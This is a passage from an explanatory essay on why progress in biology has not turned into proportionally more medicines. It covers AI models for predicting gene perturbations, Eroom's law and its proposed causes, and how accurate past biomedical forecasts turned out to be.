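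The best model's score was therefore 44 percent of the way from that of a crude average to that of a repeat experiment, which is real progress. But researchers had already turned down 298 of the 300 genes in other cell lines and published the results. The leading teams started from experiments like these and adjusted them for the new cells. The contest therefore tested how well models can transfer known effects between cell types, and it provides little evidence about genes that nobody has tested.

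Even in this task, the models missed much of what makes cell types different. The real responses of different cell lines to the same change had a similarity of 0.55, where 1 means identical, but the ten leading models on the preliminary test predicted 0.77 to 0.89. They also predicted too many effects. Turning down one gene typically caused significant changes in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. Accuracy fell in a brain tumour line where the real effects were more widespread. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to what a measurement in another cell line would show.

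Better data may help more than larger models. Illumina (2026) credits its own Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of such experiments, while the runners-up carefully combined public data from 128 studies. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced in October that research agencies, companies and Biohub had committed $1.8 billion to data and tools for models of this kind.

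AI can also help people build the models faster. Wang and colleagues, who had little experience in the field, used AI agents to develop a contest entry in about a month for roughly $7,700. It scored 0.2199 and came 102nd of 807. The agents ran 4,550 experiments on a computer, but the contest allowed only two official tests a day, so they had to build a stand-in for the official scorer. The first version predicted official results poorly, and the agents improved it by comparing it with those results. A laboratory that uses AI to design cells faces a similar limit, because computers can propose designs much faster than anyone can test them in living cells.

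### Where control is already good

Some engineered organisms have been dependable for decades. In 1978 scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope research centre got *E. coli* to make human insulin, and the FDA approved the insulin in 1982. The bacterium has to make only one protein, and scientists already knew that protein's structure and function. The manufacturer purifies the insulin before anyone injects it. If half the bacteria stop working, the yield falls but the product is the same. Gene therapy inside the body has no such purification step.

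Manufacturers make most antibody drugs in cells that originally came from a Chinese hamster. Yields rose from about 0.05 grams per litre in the mid-1980s to nearly 5 grams two decades later. Companies achieved much of this by creating large numbers of cell lines and keeping the best producers, so they did not have to predict which ones would do well. Crop developers similarly insert a gene for insect resistance or tolerance of a weedkiller into many plants, discard those that grow badly and breed from the rest. More than 90 percent of the maize, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant now carries such traits, although some insects and weeds have evolved resistance. Doctors can't use this method on patients, because they can't create many variants of a person and select the best.

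Protein design comes closest to the engineering that Pande described. A protein's shape depends largely on its own sequence, researchers have about 200,000 known structures to learn from, and a laboratory can test a new design within days or weeks. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory reported that 19 percent of the proteins it tested from an AI program called RFdiffusion attached to their intended targets. The rate for earlier methods was usually well under 1 percent. BindCraft, a program that another group published in 2025, averaged about 46 percent. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein.

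A protein attaching to its target involves only two molecules, however, and a treatment also has to have the right effect on the patient. In a 2017 LifeSciVC post, Booth gives the example of p38, a protein involved in inflammation. Chemists had used computers to find many molecules that bind to it well, but he described the human trials as "a veritable graveyard" because researchers had not found a safe and effective way to treat patients by blocking it.

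## Why have more scientists and better tools not brought proportionally more medicines?

Experiments on living cells are slow, but the tools for running them have improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Sequencing a human genome cost between $5,000 and $50,000 around 2010 and close to $100 by 2022, according to Markov Bio. There are also far more scientists than there used to be. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

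### More breakthroughs, the same number of treatments

More researchers can produce more breakthroughs without producing more treatments. If the number of researchers triples and each announces as many breakthroughs as before, but the number of applications stays the same, the share of breakthroughs that lead to applications falls to a third of what it was.

The extra breakthroughs may be weaker than the earlier ones. Or they may be just as good, but there is only enough money and trial capacity to turn the same number into medicines as before. In that case, cheaper trials would help patients more than extra researchers would.

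The essay *How Life Sciences Actually Work*, which draws on about 60 interviews with biologists and others in the field, cites the number of breakthroughs as evidence that biology is not slowing down. It lists nine items from Wikipedia's record of scientific events for January 2018 alone, including the first cloned monkeys and a blood test for eight common cancers. The list is fair evidence of a high rate of discovery, the essay's subject, but it doesn't show that medicine was speeding up, because none of the nine items was an approved treatment.

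Output per researcher can fall while total output rises. *Scientific stagnation*, a set of notes, points out that the world's population grew 3.75-fold between 1900 and 2000. Even if the number of scientists had grown only that much and each had become half as productive, total output would still have almost doubled.

### How far output has fallen behind

The best-known measure of the problem is Eroom's law, which Jack Scannell and three colleagues named in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years, a total fall of about a hundredfold. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals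 stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year while spending rose sharply.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a field's progress by the research effort that went into it. In medicine, one of their measures was years of life saved per published study. For cancer since the 1970s, MIT Sloan reports, this fell overall by a factor of 1.2 when they counted all studies and 4.8 when they counted only clinical trials. The measure rose until the mid-1980s and then declined.

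Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2015) compared American research with its results since 1965. According to The Hospitalist, they found that the number of scientists had grown about ninefold and the NIH budget fourfold, while the number of new drugs had doubled. Life expectancy kept rising by about two months a year.

| Output | Divided by | Period | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Industry research spending, after inflation | 1950–2010 | About 100-fold | Scannell |
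| New drugs | Scientists in the United States | Since 1965 | 4.5-fold | The Hospitalist |
| New drugs | NIH budget | Since 1965 | 2-fold | The Hospitalist |
| Years of life saved from cancer | Clinical trials | Since the 1970s | 4.8-fold | MIT Sloan |
| Years of life saved from cancer | All published studies | Since the 1970s | 1.2-fold | MIT Sloan |

All five measures fell, but by very different amounts. The longer period explains only part of the hundredfold figure, since Eroom's law implies a 32-fold fall from 1965 to 2010 alone. Growth in the number of scientists therefore cannot explain most of the rise in cost per drug. Companies came to spend far more on each project, and most of the cost of a successful drug comes from projects that failed.

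The economist Iain Cockburn argues that dividing drugs by dollars severely exaggerates any decline. The ratio gives a cure for hepatitis C the same weight as the tenth pill for high blood pressure, and he thinks output could even be rising if each drug is weighted by its value to patients. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) attributes recent worries about falling productivity in the drug industry to errors in measuring how much research companies do. Other kinds of medical research have roughly doubled since 2010, and including them by mistake makes the effort behind each drug look larger than it was. This error could affect any measure based on counts of published studies, but it can't explain a hundredfold rise in spending per drug.

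Linking research money to better health is harder still. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* found no significant correlation between what the NIH spent on groups of diseases from 2006 to 2017 and how the burden of those diseases changed. But new treatments often take more than two decades to develop, so most of the benefit of that money would not have shown up by 2017.

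### Has the trend broken?

The steep fall stopped around 2010. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026). That is about twice as many a year as before 2010. The 2025 total is 58 if it includes vaccines, gene therapies and other products that a separate FDA centre approves.

Costs have also risen more slowly than Eroom's law would predict. The accounting firm Deloitte, which surveys large drug companies every year, put the average cost of developing a drug at about $1.2 billion in 2010 and $2.2 billion in 2024. After inflation, that is a rise of roughly 30 percent, while Eroom's law would have predicted that the cost almost tripled. The group of companies surveyed changed over that period, however.

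This is a modest recovery from a very low point. If the number of drugs per dollar had doubled since 2010, it would still be about one-fiftieth of its 1950 level. The new drugs also treat fewer people. Half of the 46 approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Doubling approvals can therefore have much less than double the effect on national death rates.

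### Did scientists make the easy discoveries first?

The most common explanation is that earlier scientists already made the easier discoveries. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* illustrates this with chemical elements. A man studying his own urine discovered phosphorus in the seventeenth century, while discovering element 117 took an international team with a nuclear reactor and particle accelerators.

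Scannell and Bosley think that explaining the rising cost of drugs by saying the remaining discoveries are harder is often circular, because the usual evidence that they are harder is that drugs now cost more. The early discoveries may also look easier than they were. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin in 1928, but another team didn't start treating patients with it until 1941. Chemists also won't run out of molecules to try, because the number they could make is practically infinite.

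The economist Benjamin Jones offers a version of this explanation that can be tested separately. He argues that as knowledge accumulates, scientists need longer to learn enough to add to it. *Scientific stagnation* quotes his estimate that great innovators typically began active research at age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by its end. In physics, the age fell for a time in the early 1900s, when quantum mechanics made much of the older knowledge less necessary. So the burden of knowledge is real, but losing eight years of a career could not make drugs a hundred times more expensive.

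### Competition from old drugs

A new drug has to compete with every good drug that came before it. When a patent expires, other companies can make the same medicine, and the price often falls to about 10 percent of what it was. Scannell reports that these generic drugs filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and more than 90 percent by the time he wrote. A new antidepressant that works as well as the old ones might once have sold well, but now a new one has to be clearly better than a pill that costs a few cents.

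This makes the new drug less worth discovering, though no harder to discover. Companies therefore move to diseases that still lack good treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and some cancers that have spread. Those diseases lack good treatments largely because earlier research on them failed. So success in one field pushes research into fields where success is rarer, and the cost per drug rises even if scientists are as capable as ever.

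The explanation fits the gradual pace of the decline, since the stock of cheap drugs grows a little every year. It also fits the turn towards rare diseases. But it does not account for why the remaining diseases are so difficult to treat.

### The dispute over regulation

Many people who are optimistic about biology see slow, expensive regulatory approval as the obvious reason that very little of the field's great progress has reached patients. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, the United States passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that a drug works, and standards have risen since. Scannell notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tried new treatments on patients in ways that would horrify people today, though the method may have been extremely productive.

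Trial costs matter so much because companies pay for the failures too. If testing a candidate costs $100 million and one in ten succeeds, each approval costs $1 billion in trials. Halving the cost of testing each candidate or doubling the success rate would cut this to $500 million.

Regulators can also move quickly, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines and with the HIV drug indinavir, which the FDA approved in 1996 after a 42-day review. In both cases the need was urgent, but researchers could also quickly tell whether the treatment worked. A blood test showed within weeks whether indinavir was suppressing the virus. With Alzheimer's disease, a trial would take years to show whether a drug slows memory loss, however permissive the regulator.

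The other side replies that the science itself is difficult and slow. They say biology has made great progress, but that this progress is small compared with how much there is to understand. Evidence from outside the clinic supports this view. Biologists don't need a regulator's permission to study the unexplained genes of the minimal bacterial cell, yet they still haven't worked out what all of them do. Amyris needed no clinical trials for its farnesene yeast, but it was still years late.

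Regulation also cannot explain why more than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly for biological reasons. Most of the candidates companies have turn out not to work well enough. If approval were the main obstacle, companies would instead have a large stock of effective treatments waiting for it. Lighter rules could make each attempt cheaper and bring good drugs to patients sooner, which would be worth a lot, but they would do little to make ineffective candidates work.

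### Findings that other laboratories cannot repeat

Some drugs fail because the finding behind them was false. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. They completed only 50, from 23 papers, because the original papers often left out details of the method and some scientists did not share data or materials.

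In those 50 experiments, the researchers could compare 158 effects with the originals. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85 percent smaller. The researchers applied five tests of success to the 112 effects with suitable numbers, and 46 percent passed at least three. One common test is whether the repeat gives a statistically significant result in the same direction, and 43 percent of the positive findings passed it. About 87 percent should have passed if the originals had been right.

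Companies have reported worse results. Bayer could confirm 25 percent of the promising studies it tried to repeat and Amgen 11 percent, but neither published enough detail for others to check their findings. One institute tested more than 100 potential drugs for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, in a type of mouse in which earlier studies had reported benefits. None of the drugs worked, and eight had already failed in trials on people.

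A failed replication does not prove the original result wrong, since the second team may have missed a step. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, also raise the opposite error, in which laboratory research leads scientists to abandon treatments that would have worked. Nobody knows how often this happens, and stricter standards for laboratory evidence could make it more common.

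Unreliable findings waste money, but they could explain a sixty-year decline only if findings had become less reliable over that time. There is no similar replication project from the 1960s to compare with. Replication also tests only whether an experiment gives the same result again. A drug may consistently cure one type of mouse and still not work in people.

### Why a slightly worse test can cancel out a much faster one

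Scannell and Bosley think the main trouble is weak predictive validity, the poor match between results in laboratory models and results in patients. They built a mathematical model of drug development to find out how much it matters. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Each candidate drug has a laboratory score and a true score, which is how well it would do in patients.
2. The two scores have a correlation between 0 and 1. At 1, the laboratory ranks the candidates exactly as patients would. At 0, its ranking is no better than chance.
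3. The company develops only the candidates with the highest laboratory scores. Faster screening lets it be choosier, for example by taking the best one in 10,000 instead of the best one in 1,000.
4. A chosen candidate succeeds if its true score is above a set level.

In the model, both scores follow a bell curve. The next table shows the share of chosen candidates that would succeed in patients if one in 100 of all candidates would.

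| Correlation | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |

If a company picks the best one in 1,000 candidates and the correlation is 0.6, 35 percent of its picks succeed. If the correlation falls to 0.5, the company has to screen ten times as many candidates to keep that success rate. Offsetting a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 takes about a hundred times as much screening. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 too small to notice, while everybody notices a machine that works ten times faster.

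More scientists and better tools have not brought proportionally more medicines because a faster search with a poor test mostly finds candidates that pass the test but don't work in patients. For example, a compound may shrink tumours in mice only because of some peculiarity of mice. The more compounds a company screens, the more of these it will find, and they crowd out the few that would help people.

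Adding more tests of the same quality helps little. In another version of the model, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, the company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests at 0.6, it screens 70, and the candidates that pass all three are worse on average. With four tests at 0.3, it screens about 739, and more than half of those that pass all four are still failures.

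Scannell and Bosley argue that predictive validity fell despite better tools because companies stopped using the models that worked best. Drugs that cured bacterial infections in animals usually cured them in people too, so researchers found excellent antibiotics. Once the patents ran out, companies had little reason to keep using those models. Scientists still use the poor models because those never led to a cure and nothing better is available. The average quality of the models in use therefore falls, even if no individual model gets worse.

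This also explains the recovery after 2010. Modern genetics lets researchers identify patients whose disease comes from a single faulty gene, and a cell or mouse with the same fault is a fairly good model of their disease. That has helped with rare diseases and some cancers, which account for many of the new approvals. It has helped much less with common diseases that have hundreds of genetic causes.

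The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody has measured the decline in predictive validity. Measuring it would require testing many drugs in both laboratory models and people, including drugs that looked bad in the laboratory, and no ethics committee would allow that. Scannell and Bosley's model shows that a small decline would be enough to cancel out the gains in speed, but they present the decline itself as a hypothesis. Even so, declining predictive validity combined with competition from cheap old drugs is the best explanation, because it accounts for both the long fall and the partial recovery in rare diseases.

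It also suggests that much research money is misdirected. A company can patent a new molecule, but once it has shown that a better disease model works, its competitors can use what it learned for free. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials, and Scannell says nearly everyone involved thought the disease models behind them were inadequate.

### Is this what growing effort normally buys?

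Slate Star Codex argues that nobody should have expected output to keep up with the number of scientists. American life expectancy at 65 was rising by about two years per decade in 1930. If that rate had grown in proportion to the number of medical researchers, it would have reached ten years per decade by about 1955, and people would soon have stopped dying of old age. Other fields show the same pattern. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites Bloom and colleagues' estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

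If this is right, the gap is not a sign that medical research has gone wrong, and reforms may not close it. But more scientists and breakthroughs would also be no reason to expect faster progress. Chipmaking also gained more from its added researchers than medicine did. Eighteen times as many researchers kept the number of transistors growing by about 35 percent a year, so each year's improvement was larger than the last, while nine times as many scientists in medicine only doubled the number of new drugs.

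Another reply is that people overlook what medicine has achieved. They use a car or a computer every day, but they don't notice when medicine prevents a heart attack. Among American adults, the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease fell by about two-thirds between 1970 and 2022. Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that medical treatment accounted for about half of the fall in deaths from coronary heart disease between 1980 and 2000. This is good evidence against the view that biology has delivered nothing, but it doesn't affect Eroom's law, which describes the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending. Life expectancy figures already reflect the deaths that medicine prevents.

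Finally, today's research may not have led to medicines yet. The new drugs for obesity imitate a hormone that scientists identified in the 1980s. Bhaskar's *The Breakthrough Problem* traces cancer immunotherapy back to the late nineteenth century. In 1980 *Time* magazine called one version "penicillin for cancer", but it fell short. The FDA approved the first immunotherapy in 1992, but the field remained on the fringe for years afterwards, and its pioneers won the Nobel Prize only in 2018.

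Such delays do distort the comparison between drugs and scientists. If the number of scientists grows by 5 percent a year and a treatment takes 24 years to develop, this year's treatments come from a workforce less than a third the size of today's. Dividing those treatments by today's workforce makes scientists look less than a third as productive as they were. But with steady growth, the same distortion would have applied in 1970 and 1990, so it would make productivity look too low every year without making it fall. The decline also lasted six decades, which is too long for a delay of two or three decades to explain.

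## Were earlier forecasts about biology right?

People have published forecasts of when advances in biology would happen since at least the 1960s, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. Some forecasts described things that still do not exist in any similar form. Other predicted advances did happen, but later than forecast, which suggests that the forecasters understood the science and misjudged how long everything else would take.

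How accurate forecasts appear depends heavily on who grades them. Supporters of the futurist Ray Kurzweil have said that 86 percent of his predictions came true. The software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, checked the list behind that figure and counted 7 percent. Vague forecasts leave the most room for such disagreement, so forecasts that name both a result and a year are the fairest to grade.

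### What experts in the 1960s expected

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a survey run for RAND, an American research organisation. Eighty-two people in six panels answered four rounds of questionnaires. Between rounds, they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could change their own. For each advance, the report gives the median of the years by which panel members thought it had an even chance of happening.

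One of the panel's forecasts about biology was very accurate. It predicted that by 2000 scientists would be able to correct some hereditary defects by changing genes, and the Paris team reported its success with immune-deficient babies that year. A minority had thought this would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to treat the embryo. But the panel was asked only about feasibility, and the first European approval of a gene therapy took another 12 years.

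The same panel expected general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 1994. According to Time's *The Futurists*, nearly all experts agreed that such diseases would be "virtually wiped out" by 2000. No general vaccine exists, and AIDS, unknown in the 1960s, killed more than a million people in 2000.

RAND's own review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists oral contraception among the successes. This was an easy prediction, because the FDA had approved the pill in 1960, four years before the survey.

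In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate the forecasts, and about 45 percent turned out to be accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks they meant that this many would come true. He reasons that they described a separate list of less likely innovations as bets at odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent, so they must have considered the main list more likely than that.

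Two of the four lowest-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years. Other medical forecasts did better. By 2000 fertility clinics could let parents choose a child's sex, as the book had predicted. It also predicted fairly effective control of appetite and weight, which came about two decades late. In 2021 the FDA approved semaglutide for obesity. It was the first drug to give typical patients a large weight loss.

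Forecasts about biology fell short, as did those about most other fields. In Albright's study, about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were good, but fewer than half were good in each of the other fields. The economist John Kay similarly argues that someone in 1966 who assumed that drugs, materials and transport would keep improving at their recent pace would have expected far more progress than happened. That person would have underestimated progress only in electronics.

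### What the Human Genome Project was supposed to bring

Francis Collins, who led the American government's part of the Human Genome Project, said at a news conference in June 2000 that "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in another 15 or 20 years. He also made more detailed forecasts for each decade up to 2040, and in 2021 the trade magazine GEN asked specialists how accurate they had been so far.

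Collins was much too cautious about the cost of reading DNA. He expected a complete human genome to cost less than $1,000 by 2030, but the sequencing company Illumina said it had reached that price in 2014. He also predicted that by 2020 doctors would choose cancer treatments based on a tumour's molecular features, and he was roughly right. Doctors now routinely do this for some lung, breast and bowel cancers, though many tumours have no matching drug.

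He also expected that by 2020 doctors would check how a patient's genes affect their response to a drug before prescribing it. Such testing was still rare in 2021. Many doctors don't know how to act on the results, and insurers often don't pay for the test, even though it is fairly cheap and most people carry at least one relevant gene variant.

Another forecast was that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010. GEN says this came true a little late, dating success from the American approvals of 2017 and 2019. But if success means that the treatment worked in selected patients, the Paris trial had already achieved it.

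GEN concludes that the list has been fairly accurate. That is a reasonable judgment of the individual items, although some of the specialists it asked run companies that sell the technologies. The news-conference forecast was less accurate. By 2020 genetics had changed the treatment of several cancers and rare diseases, but most patients with common diseases were taking medicines developed without the genome project's help.

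### Cancer by 2015 and new organs by 2020

In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the head of the US National Cancer Institute, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He meant that people would still get cancer but would live with it as they do with other chronic diseases. In 2015 about 596,000 Americans died of cancer. The age-adjusted death rate had fallen by about a sixth since 2003, which is a large benefit but far short of the goal.

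The forecasts in *Mastery Over Life* (Halal, 2008) come from TechCast, a project that pools experts' estimates. Its experts thought von Eschenbach was too optimistic, and expected cancer patients to live almost as long as other people by 2022. This has happened for some cancers, including one form of leukaemia that patients control with a daily pill, but more than 600,000 Americans still died of cancer in 2022.

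The panel also expected artificial organs to replace the heart, lungs, kidneys and liver by 2020, give or take four years, though a summary in the same chapter gives 2015. Surgeons implant mechanical pumps to help failing hearts, but complete artificial hearts mostly keep patients alive until a transplant, and no implantable artificial lung, kidney or liver is in routine use.

TechCast forecast that 30 percent of genetic diseases would have cures by about 2024, give or take five years. Halal puts the number of these diseases at about 5,000, so 30 percent would be 1,500. Only about a dozen gene therapies have been approved, so the forecast can no longer be met, even by 2029, the late end of its range.

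The experts reported only moderate confidence, roughly 56 to 71 percent, so they expected some misses. They also did well on electronic medical records, which were rare in American hospitals when Halal wrote. Most hospitals had them by the forecast date of 2014, after Congress voted to subsidise them. Hospitals could adopt them without any new discoveries in biology, by buying software and changing how they worked.

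| Forecast | Made by | Date made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes is feasible | RAND panel | 1964 | 2000 | Right: first clear success reported in 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | RAND panel | 1964 | 1994 | Wrong |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Kahn and Wiener | 1967 | 2000 | Wrong |
| Fairly effective control of appetite and weight | Kahn and Wiener | 1967 | 2000 | Right but late: 2021 |
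| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | Francis Collins | About 2000 | 2010 | Right for selected patients; late for American approval (2017) |
| Doctors check patients' genes before prescribing | Francis Collins | About 2000 | 2020 | Not on time: still rare in 2021 |
| A human genome costs less than $1,000 | Francis Collins | About 2000 | 2030 | Right and early: 2014 |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | Ray Kurzweil | 2001 | 2011 | Wrong |
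| No more suffering or death from cancer | National Cancer Institute | 2003 | 2015 | Wrong |
| Artificial hearts, lungs, kidneys and livers | TechCast | 2008 | 2020 ± 4 years | Not on time |
| Near-normal life expectancy for cancer patients | TechCast | 2008 | 2022 | Wrong overall; right for a few cancers |

People remember famous successes and embarrassing failures best, so the forecasts in the table are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate a success rate for forecasts about biology.

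### Why forecasters missed

Forecasters were most accurate about what a tool would be able to do and least accurate about what it would do for patients. On Collins's list, cheap sequencing arrived 16 years earlier than predicted, but one of its most obvious uses was late. Forecasts based only on the price of sequencing leave out the other steps needed to improve prescriptions. Researchers have to show which genes matter for which drugs, doctors have to learn what to do about them, and someone has to pay.

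Sometimes the obstacle to an application is biological. Researchers had long predicted a hormonal contraceptive for men because one for women worked so well. But a woman usually releases one egg a month, while a man makes millions of sperm a day. American Medical News (2005) quotes a family-planning specialist who says the male system "is not meant to shut down and start back up easily".

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, writing for Project Syndicate, uses the term "horizon bias" for people's tendency to assume that they will soon reach a solution they can picture. His main example is Judah Folkman's work on starving tumours of blood. He quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, as saying in the 1990s that Folkman would cure cancer in two years, though Watson disputed the quotation. Folkman claimed only that he could take good care of a mouse with cancer. Bevacizumab, the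 best-known drug to come from this line of work, modestly extends some patients' lives.

Agar's explanation fits these cases, but he chose them because the hopes failed, and he does not test whether people who can picture a solution are more optimistic than people who can't. In another of his examples, childhood leukaemia, anyone who thought in 1948 that the end of the disease was in sight was wrong about the date but right about the approach. In the 1940s Sidney Farber gave children with leukaemia drugs that block the vitamin folic acid, and their cancer disappeared for a while but came back. Doctors still use a drug of this type, now in combination with others, and about nine in ten American children with the most common childhood leukaemia survive at least five years.

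Luu blames mistaken forecasts on a habit of applying one big idea to everything, which for Kurzweil is that technology improves exponentially. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Church now suggests roughly that rate for 2050. Luu points out that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil had rounded up and then assumed that the rise would accelerate. He has since moved the date to 2029.

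The futurists Luu could score were right 3 to 10 percent of the time. People who knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes did much better. The futurists' record is better evidence than a few anecdotes, because Luu took their names from someone else's list. But he admits that he chose the successful group from memory, and they mostly made forecasts about technology companies. His review is good evidence that futurists who extend trend lines forecast poorly, but it provides little evidence about whether biologists can forecast biology.

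Forecasters may also promise a lot in order to win funding or motivate people. The head of a government institute has to persuade Congress to fund it, and a company has to persuade investors. Eric Green, who ran the American genome institute when GEN interviewed him, said that bold predictions help create excitement and speed up progress. If a forecast is partly meant to motivate people, its author has less reason to make it accurate. The best way to find out how much these incentives affect forecasts is to ask scientists for predictions when they have nothing to gain.

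### When researchers forecast in private

Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University has run several such tests. The group usually grades forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a scientist gives an experiment a 75 percent chance of succeeding and it fails, the score is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

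In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 experts and 58 trainees about six cancer experiments in mice that other laboratories were repeating. On average, the experts gave a 75 percent chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats with results found one. The experts' average score on this question was 0.55, worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

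Five experiments is a very small sample, and because all five failed, any optimistic forecast was bound to score badly. Two of the repeats were also hard to interpret. But in the full replication project, only 43 percent of positive findings passed the same test, far below 75 percent.

Experts who worked on the topic of an experiment scored slightly worse (0.61) than those who didn't (0.52). That gap could be due to chance, though Kahneman and Tversky would have expected closeness to the topic to hurt accuracy. The most confident experts were less accurate. The most-cited scientists did better, mainly because they were more pessimistic.

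Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of newly registered clinical trials to forecast how their own trials would go (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022). They invited 4,443 leaders, and 740 responded.

| Event | Trials with known outcomes | Average forecast | What happened | Leaders' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
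| The treatment meets the trial's main goal | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruits as many patients as planned | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| The trial finishes collecting its main data on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The trial leaders were moderately overoptimistic about whether the treatment would work, and far too optimistic about whether they would finish on time. They did have some insight into the science. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the leader of the successful one had given the higher forecast about three times in four. When one trial in a pair finished on time and the other didn't, the leader of the on-time trial had given the higher forecast for finishing on time in only 55 percent of cases, where chance would give 50 percent.

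The researchers also tested the outside view. Among several thousand other trials from the same years, 27.3 percent had finished on time. Using this base rate as the forecast for every trial would have scored 0.14, better than the leaders' 0.52. Base rates also beat the leaders' forecasts of recruitment and did about as well as their forecasts of whether the treatment would work.

Only one leader in six replied, and those who did may not be typical. But the survey was a short email that offered no payment or publicity, so a wish to impress investors can hardly explain their answers. Much of the optimism about new treatments therefore seems sincere. It is greatest about schedules, which helps explain why so many forecasts come true later than predicted.

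### A panel that did better

Experts can make more sober forecasts when asked for probabilities in a structured discussion. In 2001, RAND researchers asked panels on Alzheimer's disease and heart disease how likely various advances were to be in wide use within 20 years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, had new panels check the forecasts about 17 years later. The new panels judged 15 of the 17 forecasts to be close to correct or at least in the right direction.

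The grading was lenient. Graders counted a forecast as close to correct if the first panel had given an advance a low chance and it had not happened but research continued. Some of the graders had also sat on the original panels. The experts had rated only one forecast 100 percent certain, that magnetic resonance imaging would replace a common invasive test of the heart's arteries, and it was wrong.

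Even so, these panels doubted some claimed breakthroughs. The Alzheimer's experts gave each of their five advances at most a 40 percent chance, while a well-known researcher was telling the press that several drugs to slow the disease would soon be available. The heart panel gave only a 10 percent chance to growing new blood vessels instead of operating on blocked ones, although an article the year before had called this approach a "breakthrough technology". The approach did not come into wide use.

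One of the Alzheimer's forecasts now looks right but slightly late. The panel gave a 30 percent chance to a treatment that would mildly to moderately slow the established disease. In 2023, the FDA fully approved lecanemab, which slowed decline by 27 percent in its main trial.

The panels also missed three important advances, including a way to replace a heart valve through a blood vessel, without opening the chest. Collins's list left out gene editing. Forecasters who are too hopeful about known discoveries can still underestimate the field as a whole, because they can't count discoveries that nobody has made yet.

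### The vaccines that came early

COVID-19 vaccines are the best counterexample to the view that experts always promise too much. In late June 2020, Kimmelman's group asked 28 vaccine specialists, with a median of 25 years' experience, when they expected three milestones to occur in the United States or Canada. Kish (2020) reports their average answers in *McGill-CMU Study*.

| Milestone | Best guess | Soonest | What happened |
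|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | March 2021 | December 2020 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | March or April 2021 | February 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | September or October 2021 | June 2021 | April 2021, for all American adults |

All three milestones came before even the earliest forecast dates. The specialists also gave a 40 percent chance that the first large trial would fail to show that a vaccine worked. The first large trial to report, from Pfizer and BioNTech, found that their vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases.

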